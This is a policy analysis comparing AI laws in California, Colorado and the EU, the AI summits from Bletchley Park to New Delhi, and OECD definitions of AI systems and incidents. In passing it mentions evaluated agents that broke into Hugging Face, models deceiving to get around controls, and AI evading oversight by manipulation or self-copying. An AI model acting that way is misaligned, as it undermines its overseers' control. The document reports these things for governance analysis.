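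Developers have 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The threshold for these reports is sometimes much lower than 50 casualties, because a loss of control that injures one person qualifies. If nobody is hurt and no catastrophic risk has materialised, the developer has to report only if the model used deception to get around its controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Even then, the developer does not have to report deception that occurred in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI was evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so whether California requires a report of a breach like that one depends partly on what the evaluation was designed to test.

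Foreign regulators will learn little from these reports. The law exempts them from public records requests and lets officials share them with state and federal bodies, but does not mention foreign governments. From January 2027, the public will get an anonymized yearly summary.

### Colorado drops the duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's legislators began with near-term harm. Their 2024 AI Act defined *algorithmic discrimination* as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability, and it set no minimum number of victims. Companies that built or used "high-risk" systems owed a duty of reasonable care and, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, had to carry out annual impact assessments.

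Colorado's original AI Act never came into force. The legislature first moved its starting date from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, which Morrison Foerster (2026) called a "last-minute overhaul". The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a lawsuit by xAI, the company behind Grok, could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

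Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), traces Colorado's retreat to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to postpone parts of its own. The EU's delay thus became an argument for changing Colorado's law, although neither government is legally required to follow the other.

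The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates *automated decision-making technology* and does not use the term "artificial intelligence" in its main definitions. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output used in decisions about individuals. The law applies when that output materially influences a decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits.

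People affected by such decisions have procedural rights. A company must tell them that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the technology played. They can correct wrong personal data and ask for review by a trained person with the authority to overrule the system, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

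The new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for annual assessments. Discrimination remains illegal under older state laws, and the act makes clear that using an automated system is no defence. It also bars a software supplier and its customer from using a contract to shift liability for their own discriminatory acts onto each other. Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time. The law takes effect halfway through that year, but the sum still suggests that the legislature does not expect many investigations.

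### Europe measures uses and models separately

In the EU's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definitions set no number of deaths or sum in euros at which regulation begins. Regulation depends first on what a system is for or what a model can do.

The Act's scale for uses applies to AI systems of any size. An annex lists *high-risk* uses in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Certain AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, are also high-risk. One entry in the annex covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Recital 58 of the Act explains that claimants typically depend on these benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authority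 that decides. European Commission guidance excludes a tool that only recommends which official should assess an application, since it does not evaluate the applicant.

For general-purpose models, the Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can contest this. According to the European Commission, training on that scale was estimated to cost tens of millions. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure.

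This definition changes as the technology advances, so a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2025 may no longer be among the most advanced two years later, even though it is no less dangerous. The fixed number has the opposite problem, because more models exceed it every year. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice assumed that between five and 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider raising it or adding capability tests.

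The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it gains a recognised way of showing that it complies with the Act. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- loss of control;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

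Signatories must also look for other systemic risks in areas such as discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. For each risk they find, they analyse how it might arise, test the model, and decide whether the risk is acceptable by criteria they set in advance. If it is not, they add safeguards and assess it again. They must complete this process and send the Commission a report on it before they put the model on the market.

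Discrimination has an awkward place in the code. The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but even a crude scoring program can discriminate. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, includes discriminatory content among the possible systemic risks, alongside major accidents, but the code leaves it off its list of four.

The EU amended the timetable in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready to check compliance.

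| Rules | Original start | Start after the July 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI "nudification" and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the annex | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
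| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

Other high-risk systems already in use when the rules start are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The amendments weakened some protections, but they also outlawed tools like the one Grok's users had exploited. The ban covers systems intended to make such images and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them because their developer has not put adequate safeguards in place.

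### One benefits system and one attack

Two hypothetical cases show how the laws differ. In the first, a public agency uses a small scoring model that wrongly denies benefits to 20,000 claimants from one ethnic group. In the second, a large company's general-purpose model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, gives a group of attackers expert help in making a chemical weapon. They release it and kill 60 people.

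| Law | Benefits system | Chemical attack |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Does not apply | Applies: a published safety framework beforehand, a report within 15 days afterwards |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Probably applies: notice, an explanation within 30 days, human review on request | Does not apply |
| EU, high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Applies: the developer must detect, prevent and correct bias | Does not apply |
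| EU, systemic risk | Does not normally apply | Applies: risk assessment and safeguards before release; signatories of the code report a death within 10 days |

California's law does not cover the benefits case, for several reasons. The scoring model is far too small to be covered, and nobody has died. Even if each claimant had lost more than $50,000, bringing the total above $1 billion, the law would not apply, because a wrongful refusal of benefits is not a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from control. This exclusion does not imply that the claimants' loss is minor, only that it falls outside the law's categories.

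Colorado's law includes public benefits among its seven areas, but its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", and the text does not make clear whether that includes a state agency. The law would apply more clearly to a company that runs the system for the agency. It also exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so an agency might argue that the law does not cover a system that refused people benefits as suspected fraudsters.

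Even if the new act plainly applied, it would not require anyone to compare refusals across groups, which is the only way to detect this kind of discrimination. The impact assessments in the 2024 version were meant to do that. Under the new act, each claimant could find out why the system had refused them. Claimants could also still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, using records that companies must keep for three years, but they would first have to suspect a pattern.

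The EU's rules for high-risk uses fit the case best, and would apply whether there were 20 claimants or 20,000. Developers must have procedures to find and correct bias that could lead to illegal discrimination. This usually requires data on claimants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendments extend an existing exception beyond developers of high-risk systems, so that organisations using AI systems can also process this data when strictly necessary to detect bias. An agency can therefore check for bias before the main duties begin. New systems must meet those duties from December 2027, but an agency whose system was already running by then, and has not changed much since, has until August 2030. Until the duties apply, refused claimants have to rely on general equality and data protection law.

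If the agency had built its system on one of the most advanced general-purpose models, the second European scale might matter after all. The code requires a developer to report within 15 days of learning that its model led, even indirectly, to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The report would not restore anyone's benefits, but it would give the Commission a reason to look into the case.

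The chemical attack falls within California's definition, but small changes in the facts would exclude it. If 45 people had died and nobody else had been seriously hurt, the number of casualties would be too low. If the attackers had planned a bombing with ordinary explosives, the definition would not cover that kind of weapon. If the model had only repeated what a textbook explains, the exclusion for public information would apply. The developer could also argue that the risk was not foreseeable. California's approach gives companies a clear boundary but leaves out some attacks that most people would call catastrophic.

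The European code covers more but gives less certainty. A signatory has to report even a single death if its model was involved, whatever the weapon. Before release, the chemical attack clearly falls under the first of the four named risks. A conventional bombing does not, so the developer would have had to identify it while searching more broadly for risks to public security. In both jurisdictions, the families of the dead would have to seek compensation under ordinary liability law, because these laws provide none.

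California's law on catastrophic risk and the EU's rules on systemic risk are in force, but Colorado repealed its duty to prevent discrimination before it applied, and the EU delayed by 16 months the rules that would protect benefit claimants. Officials in Colorado and the EU cited the burden on companies or the lack of standards, and none of their stated reasons was that catastrophic risk should take priority. The number of companies affected is a simpler explanation than the suspicion that extinction warnings crowd out attention to present harm. Rules on automated decisions affect employers, banks, insurers, landlords and schools, all of whom have reason to object, while rules for frontier models affect a handful of developers, many of which already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as California's legislators pointed out.

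### "Systemic risk" with two meanings

EU law would treat the chemical attack as a systemic risk for the developer of the model to manage. The International AI Safety Report, which many governments consult for evidence, would class the same attack as malicious use. Its 2026 edition puts loss of control under malfunctions and reserves the heading "systemic risks" for job losses and the erosion of people's ability to think and choose for themselves. None of the four risks that the EU calls systemic therefore belongs under that heading in the report.

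Each usage makes sense in its own setting. The European one concerns how far damage from a single powerful model can spread through the businesses that build on it. This resembles the term's use in finance, where one bank's failure can bring down others. The report's usage concerns harm from society's widespread adoption of AI, even if no model malfunctions or is misused. A company cannot test a model for its effect on unemployment the way it can test for its ability to help with weapons, because job losses depend on what thousands of employers do.

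If ministers agreed to "assess systemic risks before deployment", a European official would expect developers to evaluate their models, whereas a labour ministry that had relied on the report might expect money for retraining and forecasts of job losses. The same ambiguity affects research. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce systemic risks, and found broad support for measures such as reporting safety incidents. The experts included specialists in discrimination and democratic processes as well as weapons. An official who cited the result when discussing the code's four risks, or jobs, would be applying it to a different set of risks from the one the experts considered.

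Negotiators could avoid most of this by naming the harm they mean. "Help with biological weapons" and "loss of jobs" are easier to translate accurately than "systemic risk".

### Where the compute thresholds meet

Governments have found it easier to agree on which models to watch, because the amount of computation used in training (*compute*) can be estimated before a model exists and without settling whether extinction is likely. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. Its developer would therefore have duties under EU law but none under SB 53.

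South Korea and China have come closer to California's figure, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, identifies high-performance systems by their compute, capability and social impact, with roughly 10^26 operations as a reference point. Like the EU, South Korea also regulates "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending and public services. China's safety governance framework, which is guidance rather than statute, comes from TC260, a national standards committee. According to the commentary, it has a separate tier for advanced systems "near the same marker". The commentary supports a proposal for an international reference band of 10^26 to 10^27 operations.

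The commentary also maintains that governments now agree on four extreme dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems their operators cannot control. These closely match the four in the European code, even though the governments concerned treat most other questions about AI very differently. But the commentary calls them risks that "nobody disputes" and then concedes that the last is the most debated. California's definition of catastrophic risk also differs from the list, since it leaves out manipulation and covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight.

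Even if California and the EU adopted the same compute threshold, crossing it would have different legal effects. Passing 10^26 operations in California brings a developer within the law, while passing 10^25 in the EU creates a presumption that the developer can challenge. Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger, since a smaller model trained on the right biological data could be more useful to an attacker than a huge one trained mostly on ordinary text. California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a separate law. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model, taking into account the thresholds in federal law and international standards.

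## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments at an AI summit have to define risk in wording that their rivals will also accept, while legislators in Sacramento or Brussels can define it to suit their own laws. The four summits held since 2023 have each produced a non-binding declaration, and their subject has moved from the dangers of frontier models to wider access to AI.

### Bletchley Park: danger at the frontier

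Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the first summit for 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. His government set an agenda with five objectives. Four concerned the safety of frontier AI, and the fifth was to show how safe development would help people use AI for good. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

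Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the EU agreed on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They feared that people might misuse the most capable models or fail to control them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The signatories also called bias, privacy, fairness and human rights "critically important", but their agenda for joint work covered only frontier risk and left the other issues largely to existing forums.

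The more specific promises came in separate documents. Ten countries and the EU agreed with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that governments would help test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among those countries. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do such testing and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the science. It also joined Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others in an £80 million programme to support AI work in Africa.

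Some participants suggested going further by turning voluntary commitments into law, presuming models dangerous until developers had proved them safe, and letting governments test models during training. The chair recorded eight such topics for later summits, but no later declaration made any of them a common rule.

On the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, questioned its priorities in a speech at the American embassy in London. She said people call AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence (Reuters, *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI*, 2023), and she agreed that they demanded global action. But she said other threats were already doing harm and, to many people, "also feel existential" (Becker's, *Kamala Harris spotlights AI's potential harm in health insurance*). Her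 examples included an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She asked whether these threats were not existential for the people facing them.

Harris's question has moral force because it measures severity by what a victim stands to lose, whereas most discussion of extinction counts victims. But it would make a poor definition, because if losing a health plan is an existential risk, officials need another term for the end of humanity. Even the bioweapons in her speech, which she said could endanger millions of lives, are a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one unless humanity could never recover. Harris was arguing about priorities, though, as were the delegates at Bletchley. The chair's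 summary records "a range of views" on which risks should come first, and the observation that dealing with frontier risks does not rule out dealing with existing harms.

### Seoul: severe risks, without China

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, and gave it three linked goals: safety, innovation and inclusivity. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same eleven parties that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley, adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). It refers only to a "broad range of risks".

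Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were much more specific the next day. Their statement, which appears alongside the leaders' texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), begins with the need to guard against the "full spectrum" of AI risks, the phrase Reuters had quoted in its headline on Harris's speech. It then describes two ways in which a model could pose "severe risks":

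- It could give non-state actors meaningful help in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.
- It could evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without a person's explicit permission.

The ministers' statement gives the most precise account of extreme danger in any of the series' main texts. California's SB 53 later covered similar dangers and included the numerical threshold that the ministers had left out. The ministers said they would work with companies and researchers to identify the threshold at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China, the most important rival power, signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement, so the more precise terms did not have its agreement.

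The leaders also announced plans for an international network of safety institutes and noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Companies have at least partly kept this promise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

### Paris: investment takes over

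France renamed the next event the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion fund for Europe. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which Digital Watch reproduces in *AI Action Summit* (2025). The statement covers problems including digital divides, market concentration, energy use, the effects of AI on jobs and threats to reliable information, but it contains no thresholds for severe risk.

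The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Britain said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Observers attributed the American refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025).

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, made the best-known complaint about the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI. He wrote that delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The organisers moved discussion of Bengio's report to a back room, and companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Discussion of current harms, "requiring no flights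 of fancy", was also muted. He cited a *Times* report that the Americans had insisted the summit's statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the UN. The final text left out existential risk but mentioned the other two.

In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked a leaked draft for expressing concern about market concentration and the job market but "not at all about any actual risks from AI". A translator who has lost work to a chatbot might consider job loss an actual risk, and the International AI Safety Report appears to as well, since it devotes a section to jobs.

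Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract from near-term harm. If the warnings had been taking time away from near-term harm, a summit that dismissed them should have had more time for it, but he says the time went to investment instead. The evidence is weak because it covers one event, described by one critic who wanted more attention to extreme risk, but it agrees with most of the research on the distraction argument.

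The change of subject began before Donald Trump returned to the White House. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, attributes much of it to the new administration but notes that France had changed course earlier. In 2022 the French government proposed that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models. By late 2023 France, Germany and Italy were opposing such rules. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and a promising French AI company, Mistral, had emerged. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the Act could kill it.

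### New Delhi: access for all

In February 2026, India became the first developing country to host a summit in the series. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, called it the largest AI summit ever, with hundreds of thousands of visitors over six days. Narendra Modi's government organised the agenda around seven themes, or "chakras", including skills, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. The summit's motto was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all".

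The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, names no specific danger from AI. It comes closest when it says that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, and then supports industry-led voluntary measures. It aims to keep people from missing out on AI's benefits, and calls for affordable connectivity, computing resources, training and energy-efficient systems.

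Far more governments endorsed this text than any of the earlier ones. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations, the embassy lists 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The embassy's list includes the United States, Russia, Britain and China, although China had been almost absent from the event, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. Michael Kratsios, representing the White House, had said in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." That position still left room for an American endorsement because the declaration sets no rules. It mostly "takes note" of initiatives such as a charter on spreading access to AI, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

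AI companies also promised to produce evidence on how people use AI, which governments could use in policy on jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Their second promise was to improve how AI works in under-represented languages. These commitments would be useful to a ministry in a developing country but would not limit a dangerous model.

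Reactions were mixed even among people who care more about present harms than extinction. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that the motto had made it credible to talk about happiness and welfare, and that no Western summit would have used it. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, was still waiting for discussions of lost jobs, power infrastructure and the effect on artists. Coding tools could displace India's vast technology workforce, so it is hard to explain the lack of discussion about lost jobs by saying that developing countries have other priorities.

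As in Paris, much of the talk about safety took place in side sessions. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records one at which Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, said governments and companies should occasionally slow down or pause to test and audit systems. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described a new AI safety network among Southeast Asian states. He wanted a permanent institution, so that work on AI risks would continue when governments changed.

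### What a word count shows

Counts of a few words give a rough measure of how the declarations' subject changed. The table below covers the body of each declaration, without titles, annexes or lists of signatories. The counts include names such as "AI Safety Summit" but not related words such as "safe" or "inclusivity". For Seoul, they cover the leaders' declaration, not the ministers' statement. For Paris, the table shows only whether a word occurs.

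| Declaration | "safety" | "catastrophic" | "human rights" | "inclusive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fall from 12 to 8 between Bletchley and Seoul means little, because the Seoul text is little more than half as long. The zeros for New Delhi mean more, because that declaration is longer than Seoul's. It doesn't contain even the word "risk". The zero for "inclusive" is misleading, because the New Delhi declaration focuses more on who benefits from AI than any other in the series, but uses words such as "access" and "affordable" instead. The text has no such substitute for "human rights". References to near-term harm therefore disappeared along with references to catastrophe, while the number of endorsements rose from 29 to about 90.

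### The report commissioned at Bletchley

Bengio's report has kept closer to the subject of the first summit. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 100 experts contributed in all. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. They comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish. Governments have more power over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

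This independence lets the writers be blunt, but a government that nominates an adviser does not thereby accept their conclusions. The 2026 edition does not list the United States among the countries on its panel. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. Many American researchers still took part, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, as a senior adviser.

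The 2026 edition sorts risks by how the harm comes about.

| Group | What goes wrong | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI to do harm | Scams, blackmail and intimate images; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | The system fails or acts against people's intentions | Unreliable output; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Widespread use changes society | Jobs; people's ability to make their own choices |

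Sorting risks by cause puts near-term and catastrophic harms in the same groups. A deepfake used for blackmail is grouped with a biological weapon, and a chatbot's false answer with a system that nobody can shut down. A ministry can therefore use the scheme without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

The report traces disagreement about loss of control to its causes. Some experts think it could end in human extinction, while others think that implausible. The report breaks the question into three parts: whether systems will be capable of undermining human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity. Sceptics can then say which part of the argument they reject. One might doubt that systems will ever be capable enough, while another expects monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report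 does not estimate how many experts hold each view.

The report treats jobs similarly. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, but other research found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Economists' forecasts differ more widely than these findings, largely because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. The report explains this disagreement rather than averaging the forecasts into a figure that few economists would defend.

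The report has given people who work on frontier risk shared terms. The clearest sign is that the UN's scientific Panel used almost the same three conditions when it analysed the breach of Hugging Face in 2026. The report has been much less successful across the three framings. The second edition left bias and privacy to others, including the UN Panel, so it has little vocabulary for an official concerned with discrimination. A footnote notes that the EU uses "systemic risk" in another sense, which helps careful readers, but both meanings remain in use. The governments that met in New Delhi about two weeks after publication did not mention the report in their declaration or adopt its three groups.

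Part of the gap is deliberate, because the report makes no policy recommendations. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a session in Delhi at which Nelson defended limiting the report to what researchers know. Bengio suggested that scientists set out several policy options and their likely consequences without choosing between them. That might make the report's terms more useful to negotiators, who now have to work out for themselves what a finding implies for a draft text.

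### The safety institutes change their names

The institutes that governments founded to test frontier models also moved away from the word "safety". Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to cover everything from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. The United States founded its own institute in the same month. In November 2024, ten members formed an international network. In its mission statement, published by the American standards agency NIST, the network promised a common technical understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations".

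Within days of the Paris summit in February 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kraus sees the statement on bias as a retreat from the 2023 pledge, though he notes that one might call the new name a surface-level makeover. The change hurt research on near-term harm more than research on extreme risks, which continued. The International AI Safety Report, for which the institute provides the secretariat, uses its 2025 tests of how well models perform the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers. In Delhi, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, said it tests models before and after release and offers outsiders free software, called Inspect, for running their own evaluations.

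The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. Its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This complicates its part in the network, because European officials who share test methods with the center now deal with a body that is also instructed to resist foreign rules, possibly including their own. Kraus links the change to a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The words "security" and "standards" attract less suspicion, and much of the testing can continue under either name.

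### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It backed the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and the New Delhi declaration, and it nominated an adviser to Bengio's report. The summit will take place about a month after the UN's Global Dialogue meets in New York, where every member state can already discuss access and capacity building. AI Safety Connect, the group that organised the side session with Cormann, also plans to hold meetings in Switzerland.

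A smaller summit could focus on issues that the larger UN forum is unlikely to settle. The most specific unfinished item from the earlier meetings is the Seoul ministers' plan to define thresholds for severe risk. To take it up, the Swiss would need the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, and China, which did not sign the statement containing the plan.

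## The OECD's definitions of an AI system and an AI incident

Governments at the summits have still not agreed on when a model's risks become severe, but many already share a definition of an AI system, and some are starting to share a definition of an AI incident. Both definitions come from the OECD, which cannot legislate. Legislators copied its wording largely because they needed a definition and dozens of governments had already approved the OECD's.

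### From principles to statutes

Ministers adopted the OECD AI Principles on 22 May 2019, and the OECD calls them the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five of them describe trustworthy AI, which should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be secure and safe, and have someone accountable for how it works. The other five advise governments on subjects such as research, skills and international cooperation. A revision in May 2024 added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The Principles include both safety and rights but do not rank one above the other.

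In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil, welcomed principles drawn from this text, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said at the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* in Geneva in July 2026 that Japan had based its national AI law on the Principles.

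Legislators have borrowed the definition of an *AI system* more directly. It starts with "a machine-based system" and has five further parts. The OECD's governing council revised all five on 8 November 2023.

| Part | 2019 | 2023 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A chatbot acquires some objectives from training, without anyone programming them |
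| Operation | Not described | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input, including rules and data, is central to how a system works |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | Generative AI produces text, images and video |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Variation | "varying levels of autonomy" | Adds "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use, as when voice recognition adjusts to a speaker |

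The change to the wording on objectives matters most for loss of control, because under the 2019 definition a lawyer could have argued that a system pursuing a goal nobody chose was not an AI system. The OECD made the change for a technical reason, so governments could accept it without taking a view on the risk of losing control.

The timing also helped, because EU negotiators were in the last weeks of bargaining over the AI Act. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the Act was expected to use the revised text. The OECD had wanted this, and updated the definition before finishing its wider review of the Principles, partly to align with rules under discussion in the EU and Japan.

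The AI Act repeats the OECD's 2023 wording on objectives, inference, outputs and environments, but changes the part on autonomy and adaptiveness. An AI system in EU law is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD had just dropped "operate with varying levels" because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy rises and falls, but the EU restored the phrase in a sentence about a single system. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a model that never changes after its release still counts. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI keeps the OECD's version almost intact but replaces "can influence" with "may influence".

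California's SB 53 and Colorado's original AI Act define AI in terms close to the OECD's. Legislators with such different priorities could use similar wording probably because a definition of AI does not settle which harms a law should prevent.

### Incidents, hazards and disasters

Defining harm is more contentious. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, compared more than 30 existing frameworks and proposed definitions that a committee of OECD governments approved. An *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

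- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance, including a near miss, that could plausibly lead to an incident. The other terms depend on how serious the harm is.

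| Harm | It has happened | It could plausibly happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four kinds | Incident | Hazard |
| A death, or serious harm of the other kinds | Serious incident | Serious hazard |
| Disruption that may exceed a society's capacity to cope | Disaster | Serious hazard |

The definitions cover much of what worries people focused on near-term harm. Hate speech and disinformation count as breaches of rights. Training a model on protected material can be an incident before anyone uses the model. Several small incidents can also add up to a serious one, so the OECD's terms can describe damage that accumulates slowly, which California's law excludes.

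The terms are less precise for the most severe harms. Perset and Aranda based *disaster* on definitions from the UN's disaster-risk office and the Red Cross, which are about societies trying to cope. Human extinction would technically qualify. The practical difficulty is with warnings, because *serious hazard* covers both a threat to one person's life and a threat to everyone's.

Perset and Aranda also leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means. They aligned their definition of a serious incident with the draft EU AI Act, but the EU text treats any infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident, whereas the OECD requires the violation or breach itself to be serious. An EU regulator could therefore count a case as a serious incident when a government using the OECD's definition would not.

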